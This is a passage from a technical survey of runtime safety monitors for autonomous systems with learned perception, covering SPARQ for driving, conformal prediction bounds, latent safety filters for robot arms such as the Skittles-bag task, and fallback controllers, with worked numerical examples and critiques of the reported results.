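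Păsăreanu and colleagues also estimate how often a real network would violate the assumption and so trigger an alarm. For such estimates, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models an experimental Boeing taxiing system, whose network is also called TaxiNet, as a Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one. The model replaces the camera and the network with a table showing, for each true cell, how often the network reports each possible cell. According to Păsăreanu's slides, the table comes from 11,108 images. An additional run-time check on the network's internal activations passes 82.1% of these images, and repeated failures can hand control to the pilot.

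The Markov chain draws a new perception error at every step, although real errors tend to cluster. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem by building separate tables for bright and dark images and analysing 20 time steps under each condition. But within each condition, errors at successive steps are still independent given the true state, so the model does not capture a marking that misleads the network for several seconds.

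## Driving in traffic: predicting the violation forward instead

The taxiing aircraft needs only three state variables because nothing else moves on its runway. For a car in traffic, the state must also include the position, heading and speed of every surrounding vehicle. At four variables per vehicle, the car and ten others require 44, far too many for computing a backward reachable tube. A monitor does not need the tube if it only has to check whether the current situation and the planned manoeuvre lead to a violation. It can predict forward from that one situation instead of working backward from violations to find every dangerous one.

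### SPARQ: scoring a plan after a perception failure

Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their network, SPARQ, judges whether a car's plan is still safe when perception has missed another road user. A step-by-step analysis would generate scenes that could explain the failure, predict how everyone in them will move, and search for a better plan. The earlier method of Antonante and colleagues worked roughly like this and was too slow for a moving car. SPARQ approximates all three steps with one network, which takes three inputs:

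- the perceived scene, with the map and the recent movements of the car and the other road users;
- the estimated position and velocity of the missed road user, which a separate perception monitor has to supply;
- the plan.

The output is one of three classes: safe, risky or safety-critical. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the value of taking an action in a given situation. SPARQ is called a Q-network because it takes a plan where a Q-function takes an action, but it learns from labelled examples rather than by trial and error.

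The labels come from a slower program that scores a trajectory against seven ranked rules. Avoiding collisions comes first, followed by staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, keeping to the speed limit, making progress, and two rules about following the centre of the route. Breaking a higher-ranked rule lowers the score more. Trajectories that score below 150 are labelled safety-critical, and those above 225 are labelled safe.

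The scenes come from nuPlan, a set of recorded real drives, here from Las Vegas. For each training example, a program picks a random position in a scene. If a road user is nearby, the program deletes it, runs the planner on the incomplete scene, and scores the resulting plans in the complete one. If nobody is nearby, it leaves the perceived scene as recorded and adds a road user to the scene used for scoring. The network receives the scene given to the planner, plus the state of the missing road user, and predicts the class. The researchers produced about 1.5 million scenes this way.

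On the road, SPARQ scores the car's plan and a batch of alternatives, about 256 plans in 24 milliseconds. If the car's own plan is unsafe, the software switches to one the network rates as safe. In one test scene, SPARQ rejected a plan that would have hit an undetected car and proposed a lane change to the left. It did not rate a change to the right as safe, because another car was there. In a second scene, with a kerb on one side and a car on the other, it found no safe plan and chose a risky one that avoided the collision by leaving the road.

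### Missed violations and false alarms

On nuPlan scenes not used in training, SPARQ reached 90% accuracy and 90% recall at 42 queries per second. That recall is an average over the three classes. For the safety-critical class alone, recall was 92%, which means SPARQ missed 80 of every 1,000 violations.

The researchers compared SPARQ with three methods based on reachability. Two compute the forward reachable tube of the missed vehicle, which contains every position the vehicle can reach within the horizon, and reject any plan that enters the tube. The third computes a backward reachable tube over three seconds for two cars that both steer toward a collision. The table converts the published recall and precision for the safety-critical class into numbers of cases. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified.

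| Method | Missed per 1,000 dangerous cases | False alarms over the same data | Queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 80 | about 360 | 42 |
| Forward tube, constant speed | 80 | about 1,700 | 100 |
| Forward tube, variable speed | 10 | about 2,300 | 100 |
| Backward tube, two cars seeking a collision | 60 | about 3,100 | 100 |

SPARQ raises far fewer false alarms, but it misses eight times as many dangerous plans as the best reachability method. It outperforms the baseline on the averages over the three classes but not on safety-critical recall or speed, although Chakraborty and colleagues write that it does so on all metrics.

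The forward tubes cause false alarms because they ignore timing. A plan may cross a spot that the other vehicle could have reached only earlier or later. The backward tube is the maximal tube that Chen and colleagues recommend for goals, so it shows only that the two cars could collide if both tried to. It also ignores the car's plan. The baselines can miss violations, though worst-case methods should not, because the labels assume that vehicles can move more freely than the baselines' vehicle model allows.

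False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in ordinary driving than in the test, where every scene contained an injected failure. Chakraborty and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 8.1%. If this rate applies to the safety-critical class, and one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, the monitor would raise 920 correct alarms and about 81,000 false ones per million plans.

The number of missed violations may also be higher in practice. The test gave SPARQ the missed vehicle's position and velocity, which perception had failed to provide. If the separate perception monitor found 90% of missed vehicles, recall would drop to 83% (0.9 × 0.92), leaving about 170 of every 1,000 violations undetected. The labels are also predictions, which assume that other vehicles keep their lanes and pedestrians walk at constant velocity. A driver who swerves unexpectedly can make a plan labeled "safe" dangerous.

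Choosing among many plans adds a further risk. If 250 of 256 plans are safety-critical and the network wrongly passes 8% of them, the choice is among 20 dangerous plans and at most six safe ones. The errors may not be spread so evenly, but the paper illustrates plan repair with two scenes and does not report how often the chosen plan is safe.

### Extrapolating recent motion

Other forward monitors need neither a plan nor a model of the system. In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024) fit a polynomial to the last few observed states and extend it into the future. The simplest version, a straight line, gives the widely used time-to-collision measure, which assumes the vehicle keeps its present velocity. Higher-degree polynomials also account for acceleration and its rate of change, estimated from differences between successive observations.

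For example, a car that brakes from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² is 40, 23 and 12 m from an obstacle at one-second intervals. The last two values give a velocity of −11 m/s, so the straight line predicts a distance of 1 m after one more second and a collision soon after. The change in velocity, from −17 to −11 m/s, gives a deceleration of 6 m/s². Adding it changes the prediction to

12 − 11s + 3s²,

where s is the time in seconds. This is never below 1.9 m, so there is no alarm. The car actually stops 6.7 m from the obstacle. The prediction is too low because −11 m/s is the average velocity over the last second, while the present velocity is −8 m/s. Shorter intervals reduce this error.

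Henzinger and colleagues prove that if the motion is smooth, the error m steps ahead grows at most in proportion to (mτ)ˡ⁺¹ + τ, where l is the degree of the polynomial and τ is the sampling interval. They tested the method on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that had to stay more than 0.5 m from the edge of the track. The table shows their results for controllers that steer toward the largest gap.

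| Horizon | Method | Violations predicted | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | polynomial | 99.3% | 27% |
| 0.5 s | time-to-collision | 80.8% | 13% |
| 1 s | polynomial | 99.7% | 64% |
| 1 s | time-to-collision | 91.1% | 60% |

Doubling the horizon gave almost half a second more warning, but most of the polynomial's alarms were then false. For controllers that follow a planned path more smoothly, the polynomial beat time-to-collision on both warning time and false alarms at both horizons. A polynomial of degree two worked best for the car, and one of degree three worked best for a simulated F-16 fighter jet. Each prediction took one to two milliseconds.

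These tests used exact states, and perception noise would badly degrade the method's predictions. With independent errors of 1 cm per reading and readings 0.01 s apart, the estimated acceleration would typically be off by about 245 m/s², which would shift the position predicted half a second ahead by about 30 m. Fitting the polynomial to more readings than it needs would average out some of the noise, but Henzinger and colleagues leave this to future work.

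### Forecasting a safety measure

A network trained on past runs can learn how a system usually continues. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) use an LSTM, a type of network for time series, for this in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*. They state the safety requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), which scores each run by how well it meets the requirement. If an aircraft must stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds, the score is its lowest altitude in that time minus 750, so a negative score means a violation.

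The LSTM predicts the altitude, and the monitor calculates the safety margin from the prediction, so the same LSTM can be used for several requirements without retraining. But a prediction alone does not show how far it may be off.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a forecast into a bound with a stated probability of being correct. The designer first runs the predictor on a set of calibration runs that it was not trained on. For each run i, the score is the predicted safety margin minus the actual one,

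R⁽ⁱ⁾ = ρ̂⁽ⁱ⁾ − ρ⁽ⁱ⁾,

so a high score means the forecast was too optimistic. With k calibration runs and a permitted failure probability δ, the designer sorts the scores and takes the one at position

p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

rounded up to a whole number. This score, C, is the allowance for error. For a new run with the predicted margin ρ̂, the actual margin is at least ρ̂ − C with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

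Suppose a monitor predicts how close a car will come to an obstacle, and there are 19 calibration runs. For δ = 0.1, p = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the two highest scores are 2.1 m and 3.4 m, C is the 18th smallest score, 2.1 m. When the monitor predicts a distance of 3 m, the bound is 3 − 2.1 = 0.9 m and the monitor raises no alarm. When it predicts 1.5 m, the bound is −0.6 m and it raises an alarm.

The bound holds because the new run's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the other 19, so the chance that it is among the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%. This requires only that the scores be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. The bound holds for any predictor and any error distribution, although a poor predictor leads to a large C and many false alarms.

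For the F-16, Lindemann and colleagues used 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 0.05. The bound held in 96 of 100 test runs. For a simulated car on a long bend, it held in 95 of 100 runs with each of two controllers.

They also tried bounding the predicted altitude at each of the 200 future time steps, which shows when and why a violation is likely. To cover all steps at once, they divided δ by 200. At that level, p is 5,680, so the allowance at each step is the largest error in the calibration set. The car had only 200 calibration runs, far too few for this method.

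### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all runs, both dangerous and harmless. If 3% of runs end in a violation, a bound with δ = 0.05 can fail in every one of those runs and still meet its target. The failure classifier for taxiing avoids this weakness because its calibration set contains only images from inside the tube.

The guarantee also applies to only a single query, because Lindemann and colleagues fixed the time at which the monitor makes its forecast. A monitor on the road makes many forecasts per drive. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases, with one guarantee for a randomly chosen moment in a drive and another, the kind a safety monitor needs, for all moments of a drive at once.

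The monitor uses camera images to estimate quantities such as the distance to a pedestrian. One calibration of these estimates covers a whole family of requirements, because the requirements combine the estimates only by taking minima and maxima. If no estimate is off by more than C, the result isn't either.

In one version, the network estimates only the current quantities and the monitor keeps a record of them. In the other, the network directly estimates summaries such as the smallest distance in the last few seconds. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, the first version gave tighter bounds for requirements over short periods, but the second version's bounds were up to four times as tight over long ones. Both met their coverage target on real driving data from Waymo. But the monitor checks only the past and present, so it cannot warn of a violation in advance unless the requirement includes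 a safety margin. For the braking car, an engineer could monitor d − v²/(2a), the value function from backward reachability, instead of the distance d.

### When operating data differ from calibration data

A change in conditions breaks exchangeability. If the 19 calibration runs took place in clear weather and forecasts in fog are 4 m too optimistic, the 2.1 m allowance is always too small in fog, and more runs in clear weather would not help.

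In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) keep the guarantee by assuming a limit on how much conditions change. One measure they use is the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions assign to any event. The designer then picks a higher score as C. In the example with 19 runs, ε = 0.05 raises C from the 18th score (2.1 m) to the 19th (3.4 m), so a predicted distance of 3 m now triggers an alarm.

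If ε is as large as δ, C becomes infinite and the monitor can never rule out a violation. A monitor with δ = 0.05 therefore works only for changes smaller than 0.05, but a change from clear weather to dense fog may be close to 1. The method can still handle moderate changes. When Zhao and colleagues increased the noise in simulated F-16 altitudes from a standard deviation of 3 to 3.5 feet, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of its 80% target. The robust version met the target by using roughly the 94th percentile of the scores instead of the 80th.

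An engineer also has to know ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it in a robot-arm study from 800 runs under each set of conditions, but an engineer who had 800 runs from the new conditions could simply use them to recalibrate.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to generate data for the changed environment. Robust conformal prediction then only has to cover the difference between the generated and the real data. The evidence comes from a simulator, and the guarantee depends on a bound on the generator's error.

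Adaptive conformal inference, which Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) extend in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, corrects itself during operation. It replaces the fixed failure probability with a value αₖ that it updates after every prediction:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + γ(α − eₖ),

where α is the target, γ the step size, and eₖ is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held. For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a failure lowers αₖ by 0.045, which makes the next bound more cautious. A success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes therefore balance one failure, and the long-run failure rate approaches 10% however conditions change.

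Wu and colleagues object that this rule makes the same adjustment after a near miss as after a catastrophe. They multiply eₖ by 1 + βc, where c is the severity of the violation and β sets its weight, so a severe violation makes the next bounds much more conservative. They report fewer and less severe violations than with the standard rule.

This helps only after something has gone wrong, and a long-run average does not rule out a series of failures at the start of a fog bank. The update also requires the actual outcome of each prediction. Wu and colleagues assume that the controller knows the state, but a car that measures its distance with a fogged camera may never detect that its bound failed.

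Pilots could use conformal monitors before automated vehicles do. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) presents a proof of concept that warns test pilots of safety violations in advance. It uses a prediction model, comparisons with similar past cases and conformal prediction.

### Calculating the risk in advance

Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) combine forward prediction with stored results in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*. They divide the states into cells and model how the system can move between them, including random perception errors. For every cell and command, they calculate the lowest probability of staying safe over the next ten steps and store it in a table.

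During operation, a state estimator gives a probability for each cell, and the monitor uses these probabilities to take a weighted average of the cells' stored chances of staying safe. If the estimator gives probability 0.7 to a cell with a 99% chance of staying safe and 0.3 to one with a 60% chance, the average is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 87%. This estimate is not too optimistic on average if the model understates safety and the estimator's probabilities match actual frequencies. Cleaveland and colleagues cannot prove that the model understates safety for learned perception, because they fit its errors to simulations, which captures average behaviour rather than the worst case.

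The monitor was tested on two simulated water tanks that must neither overflow nor run dry. In 500 runs, 74 of which ended in a violation, its probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. Using the full distribution also separated safe from unsafe situations better than using only the most recent point estimate, and almost as well as knowing the true water levels.

Filling the table for 51,005 combinations of water levels and commands took about 24 hours on a large server. A third tank with 101 levels would multiply the combinations by at least 101, so the same server would need more than three months. The table gives a risk for every state in advance, much like a backward reachable tube, and the work of computing it grows in the same way with the number of variables.

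### Forward and backward reasoning compared

A backward set takes hours or days to compute, but checking a state against it afterward takes almost no time. In the nuPlan comparison, the stored reachability results processed 100 queries per second and SPARQ processed 42. A forward monitor has to repeat its prediction for every situation, but it can handle a new arrangement of vehicles without recomputing a backward set. This matters more in traffic than the speed of a single query, because the arrangement changes all the time.

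Backward sets are better for determining the last point at which the car can still avoid a collision. At 20 m/s, the car must start braking 35.3 m from the obstacle. A forecast that assumes constant speed shows the collision at that point only if it extends at least 1.8 seconds ahead. At 40 m/s, the car must start braking at 137 m, and the forecast needs 3.4 seconds. The half-second horizon that worked well for the small racing car would be far too short here. A fixed horizon of 3.4 seconds would be long enough at both speeds, but at 20 m/s it would trigger the alarm 68 m from the obstacle, almost twice the necessary distance.

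Forecasts also become less accurate over a longer horizon, as the racing car's false alarms show. Errors accumulate in backward calculations too, as with the growing boxes around a rotating preimage. But an engineer can construct a backward set so that its errors cause false alarms rather than missed violations, while a forecast of a single future can cause either. Forward reachable tubes can also be constructed this cautiously, but doing so led to many false alarms in the nuPlan test.

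The two approaches also differ in how they help after the alarm. An extrapolated path or an LSTM forecast shows where the system is heading under its present controller, which amounts to testing whether one state is in B_now, but it does not show whether another command would help. The value function for B_best shows this because its gradient gives the best evasive command. SPARQ scores many plans, so it comes closer to this than the other forward monitors, but it can only choose from the plans it receives. If it rates all of them as safety-critical, the car may be inside B_best, or the generator may have left out the one manoeuvre that works.

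Enough forward queries can produce a preimage. For one scene, Chakraborty and colleagues kept the plan fixed and moved the undetected vehicle across the map to find all the positions where it would make the plan dangerous. This works for two position coordinates, but adding heading and speed with 100 values each would take 10,000 times as many queries.

These monitors still require working backward from an observation to the possible states. SPARQ needs the position of a vehicle that the car has not detected, and the polynomial and LSTM monitors start from known states. If a reading is compatible with distances from 34.6 to 50 m, a forecast from the middle of that range may show a safe stop while one from the near end shows a collision. So a forward monitor would have to predict from every state in M⁻¹(y), or at least from the most dangerous ones.

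## Robot arms controlled from images: monitoring without a known state

Every method so far for anticipating a violation depends on a list of state variables, at least while engineers are building the monitor. Even the taxiing classifier, which needs only images in operation, learned from a tube over offset, distance and heading. For many robot-arm tasks, nobody has such a list. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, study an arm that has to pick up an open bag of small round sweets (Skittles) without spilling any. A complete state would include the position of every sweet and every fold of the bag, and the cameras cannot see inside the bag. Even with a complete state, an engineer would have to write down how the gripper, the soft bag, the sweets and the table affect one another, because without these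 dynamics there is no map to invert.

But a spill is easy to recognise in a picture, so Nakamura and colleagues learn both the description of the situation and its dynamics from recorded images.

### A safety value learned from images

Their latent safety filter has three learned parts:

- An encoder compresses the camera images into a vector z, called the latent.
- A transition model predicts the next latent z′ from z and a command u. The encoder and the transition model together form a world model.
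- A classifier l(z) is positive for safe situations and negative for failures. It learns from images that people have labelled.

The classifier recognises a spill only once there are sweets on the table. The filter also has to recognise the moments before, when the bag is rising so fast that sweets will fall out whatever the arm does. These moments form the tube B_best, with latents in place of states. As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a value function describes the tube, and l(z) replaces the signed distance:

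V(z) = min{ l(z), max over u of V(z′) }.

V(z) is the lowest classifier output still to come if the arm does its best to keep that output high. The equation has more than one solution, though. Any constant below all values of l satisfies it, and that constant would mark every situation as unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues therefore add a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over u of V(z′) }.

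This version has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it.

Suppose γ = 0.9, no sweets have fallen, and l(z) = 0.5. By the current estimate of V, lifting fast leads to a latent with a value of −0.2, lifting slowly to one with 0.1, and holding still to one with 0.4. The update uses the best of these:

V(z) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × min{0.5, 0.4} = 0.41.

If the bag is already swinging upward and even the best command leads to a value of −0.6, the update gives 0.05 − 0.54 = −0.49. The classifier output is still positive, but the value is negative because a spill is now unavoidable.

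Discounting makes V slightly too high near the edge of the tube. If the best command led to a value of −0.05, the update would give 0.05 − 0.045 = 0.005, which is just positive. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this error, and an alarm threshold above zero provides some margin for it.

In the Skittles experiment, the latent has 98,304 numbers, too many for a grid. Instead, one network learns V by reinforcement learning, and a second learns which command has the highest value. Both train on sequences that the world model predicts, so the real arm does not have to spill anything during this training.

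During operation, the filter predicts the latent that the proposed command leads to. If that latent's value is above the threshold (0.3 in this experiment), the filter lets the command through. Otherwise it replaces the command with the safest one it has learned. In the example above, it would replace both the fast and the slow lift with holding still.

### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first checked the method on a problem with a known answer, a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle. Using only images and the car's heading, the learned value function classified 97.6% of the states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a network that received the true state. So learning from images loses little accuracy when the images show all the relevant information.

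In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against collisions would have been too strict. In one unsafe sequence, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

The unfiltered controller had learned the task with a penalty for toppling blocks. The researchers also compared their filter with SQRL, an earlier method that estimates the risk of a future violation and blocks commands whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. Each row of the table covers 50 runs.

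| Method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With 50 runs per method, the drop from 36% to 20% could still be due to chance. The latent filter's clearest advantage over SQRL is that it left fewer tasks unfinished. With the stricter limit, SQRL toppled blocks about as often as the filter but left most tasks undone.

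For the real arm, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random commands, 150 in which an operator picked up the bag safely, and 150 in which the operator spilled sweets. They then deliberately trained a poor controller on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the closed end. When the bag was open, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. Three of those four spills were of a single sweet, and the other was 24% of the bag's contents.

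This is a substantial improvement, but four spills in 15 runs are compatible with a true spill rate from 8% to 55%. A well-trained controller lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

The filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour and when the tablecloth was black. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and have different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder encodes the bags similarly but that the transition model, trained only on a Skittles bag, predicts the wrong motion.

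### TAIL-Safe: learning from outcomes without a dynamics model

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) does not use a transition model. Its monitor estimates whether one fixed controller, which has learned a task by imitating demonstrations, will succeed if it continues. The result is a version of B_now, whereas the latent safety filter approximates B_best. Recorded runs of the controller are enough to train the monitor, because it does not need to predict what other commands would have done.

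The method first gives each moment a score r based on whether the object is in view, whether the image resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network adjusts the weight of each factor during the task, because the gripper inevitably hides the object just before grasping it. In a test, the score correctly identified all 152 successful runs with these adjusted weights, but none with equal weights.

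A good score now does not rule out a failure later. The program therefore works backward through each recorded run to calculate a label

qₜ = min{ rₜ, γqₜ₊₁ },

starting from +1 for a success or −1 for a failure, with γ = 0.99. At 20 steps per second, the label one second before a failure is −0.82 or lower, however good the score is at that point. A network Q learns to predict these labels from the camera image, the arm's position and the proposed command. The empirical safe set contains all combinations with Q ≥ 0.

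This labelling is somewhat crude because every step of a failed run gets a negative label, including steps before the mistake or disturbance that caused the failure.

To collect failures without damaging the robot, Ahmed and Begum built a visual copy of the scene from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran the controller in this copy about 500 times per task, with shifted objects and added noise, and around 40% of the runs failed. The copy reproduces the scene's appearance and the arm's movements, but not the forces between the gripper and the objects it touches.

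When Q is negative, TAIL-Safe changes the command in steps of 0.05 in the direction that raises Q fastest. It stops when Q reaches zero or after ten steps. Suppose Q is −0.1 and rises by 0.8 per unit of change in the command. Each step then adds 0.04 to Q, so three steps are enough. If the slope is 0.036, ten steps add only 0.018 and the correction fails.

The researchers measured the flatter slope when they trained Q without further constraints. They therefore limited how abruptly Q can change and added a training term that makes Q fall with distance from commands that worked. The average slope rose to 0.80. But this slope partly reflects how far a command is from a successful one, which is not the same as how dangerous it is.

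They tested the method on picking a particular sweet out of a cluttered scene and on placing an object in a bowl.

| Task | Setting | Runs per condition | Success without TAIL-Safe | Success with TAIL-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a sweet | simulation | 200 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Picking a sweet | real arm | 50 | 25.0% | 100% |
| Placing an object | simulation | 200 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Placing an object | real arm | 50 | 20.0% | 100% |

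Some of these percentages do not fit the number of runs, since 25% of 50 would be 12.5 successes. This matters little because the improvement is so large, though 50 successes in 50 runs still allow a failure rate of up to 5.8%. The warning time is less clear, because the paper gives it as 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 milliseconds in another. The shorter time would be less than half a control step.

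In a comparison of monitors, disagreement among five versions of the controller predicted failures hardly better than chance, because all five tended to choose the same wrong command. A safety classifier with the same architecture as Q detected unsafe steps well, but following its gradient produced a safe command only 6.9% of the time, compared with 100% for TAIL-Safe. But Ahmed and Begum used their own Q-function to decide whether a command was safe, which favours a method designed to increase Q. They left a comparison with latent safety filters to future work.

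TAIL-Safe offers no formal guarantee that a command with Q ≥ 0 keeps the arm in the safe set, because the dynamics are unknown. The researchers call the gradient a heuristic. Their claim covers objects within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their demonstrated positions. Even within that range, the visual copy had predicted success for 8% of the grasp failures seen on the real arm. The three scores also concern grasping, so monitoring for spills would require defining another score.

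### Dangers that the images do not show

These methods compute preimages of failure under a learned model. These preimages therefore omit any danger that the model cannot represent or that its training data never contained.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests this problem with a robot arm that holds a pan of wax on a hotplate. The arm has to lift the pan before the wax gets hotter than 72 °C, but a colour camera shows the wax's temperature only through melting. With a latent safety filter based on colour images, the arm failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an additional infrared camera, it lifted the pan in time in all 20.

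Kim and colleagues then trained a world model that receives only colour images but must also predict the infrared ones. With a filter based on this model, the arm again lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though generally earlier and at much more variable temperatures than with the infrared camera. They conclude that the filter had learned how to intervene but not when. Poor timing could not lower the score, because the pan always had to come off the hotplate eventually, so a rule that lifted it immediately would also have scored 20 out of 20.

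In the other experiment, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. Camera images can show a spill but not whether one is coming. The model based on colour images had predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to choose a stricter alarm threshold, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. The table shows how often the arm then completed the pouring movement in 50 trials per case.

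| Sensors | Full bottle (spill) | Empty bottle (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made the two filters about equally safe, but the one without touch did so by blocking nearly everything. It let the arm pour from an empty bottle only slightly more often than from a full one. The alarm rule would require this, since the same image could show either bottle.

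Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Latent Safety Filters* that calibration cannot always help. In one example, a cart balances a pole on a track that extends 2 m to each side. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change, which are enough to predict the pole's motion exactly but do not reveal the cart's position. In two simulated runs, the latents and commands were identical throughout, yet one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left it at the opposite end after 9 seconds. No monitor that receives only the latents and commands can distinguish these runs, and the world model makes no error that could reveal the danger.

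The states with the same latent z form its preimage under the encoder, E⁻¹(z). A latent value is a valid certificate only if it is no higher than the true safety margin of any reachable state in this preimage. Whether such a value exists depends on how the hidden variables evolve. If they settle on their own, the margin varies by a bounded amount among states with the same latent, and the designer can subtract that bound from the latent value. In one example, the latent value is 0.5 and the hidden variable can lower the true margin by at most 0.4, so a margin of 0.1 remains. If the hidden variable grows without limit and the margin falls with it, no finite deduction is enough.

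Mootz and colleagues also trained 60 encoders for the cart, half of them with the additional task of making the cart's position recoverable from the latent. For each encoder, they estimated the largest drop in safety margin between states with the same or nearly the same latent. The median estimate was equivalent to 1.6 m of track without the additional task and about 6 cm with it. The world model's prediction error was not a useful guide to which encoders were better, and was slightly higher on average for those with the additional task. The encoders received the true state instead of images. All but one of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track, so the experiment concerns what a designer could certify rather than how often accidents happen.

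The information the encoder keeps also affects false alarms. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares filters that miss the same share of hazards. A filter with a separate latent of 20 numbers, trained only on safety labels, refused about half as many safe commands as filters that used the planner's latent or one trained jointly for planning and safety. In the planner's and joint latents, almost every safe transition shared a cell with a hazardous one. The separate latent's advantage disappeared when the filters were allowed to miss 20% of hazards.

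### Dangers missing from the training data

Even when a camera shows a danger clearly, the world model may predict it wrongly because nothing like it occurred in training. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden region in the training data. When the world model predicts a path into this region, the car in the predicted images suddenly jumps to a safe place, so the value function rates the path as safe.

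Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent and measures how much they disagree. The measure leaves out randomness that all the networks predict, such as sensor noise, because this does not indicate a lack of data. With d for the disagreement, ε for its permitted limit and κ for a positive scaling factor, the classifier output l(z) becomes

min{ l(z), κ(ε − d) }.

Any transition with too much disagreement therefore counts as a failure. The value function also works backward from these transitions, so the filter steers the arm away before it reaches a situation the model cannot predict.

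Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block on the bottom one. The results table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failures | Unfinished runs | Commands replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with noise included in the measure | 18% | 28% | 51% |

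UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter but intervened about five times as often. Including noise lowered failures slightly further but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. On a real arm removing blocks from a Jenga tower, the researchers replayed 50 sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter.

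Conformal prediction on familiar runs sets ε, since no labelled examples of unfamiliar runs were available. The guarantee limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar. It does not limit how many new dangers the filter misses, and the networks can also agree on a wrong prediction.

Disagreement between the networks also cannot make up for information missing from the latent. All the networks receive the same latent and command, so their disagreement depends only on these two inputs. In the cart and pole example, it would be the same for both runs, and the filter would need a measurement of the cart's position to tell them apart.

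## After the alarm: fallback controllers and corrected commands

The filters for robot arms choose a replacement command from the same images that triggered the alarm. If the danger isn't visible in those images, the replacement may be no safer than the original command. An alarm helps only if a safe action still exists when it sounds and a controller can carry out that action without the failed estimate. The first condition depends on the window for correction between B_now and B_best. The second is harder to meet, because the value function for B_best gives the best evasive command only when the state is known.

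### Switching controllers and filtering commands

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to override an unsafe controller. In both, a primary controller (possibly a person or a neural network) proposes a command, and a simpler component passes it on or changes it. Engineers then have to verify only the simpler component.

In the Simplex architecture, this component switches to a backup controller, as in Clement and colleagues' model racing car. They computed the backup controller's safe states in advance, but the component can also simulate that controller during operation. The simulation must end in a condition the system can maintain, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane.

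An active set invariance filter instead changes the command as little as possible. It uses a control barrier function φ, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter picks the command closest to the proposed one for which

dφ/dt ≥ −α(φ),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the edge, φ must not fall any further. Well inside the safe set, it may fall quickly.

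For the car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s, φ can be the distance left after full braking, d − 33.3 m. If α(φ) equals φ per second, the filter requires a deceleration of at least

u ≥ 6 − 0.3φ.

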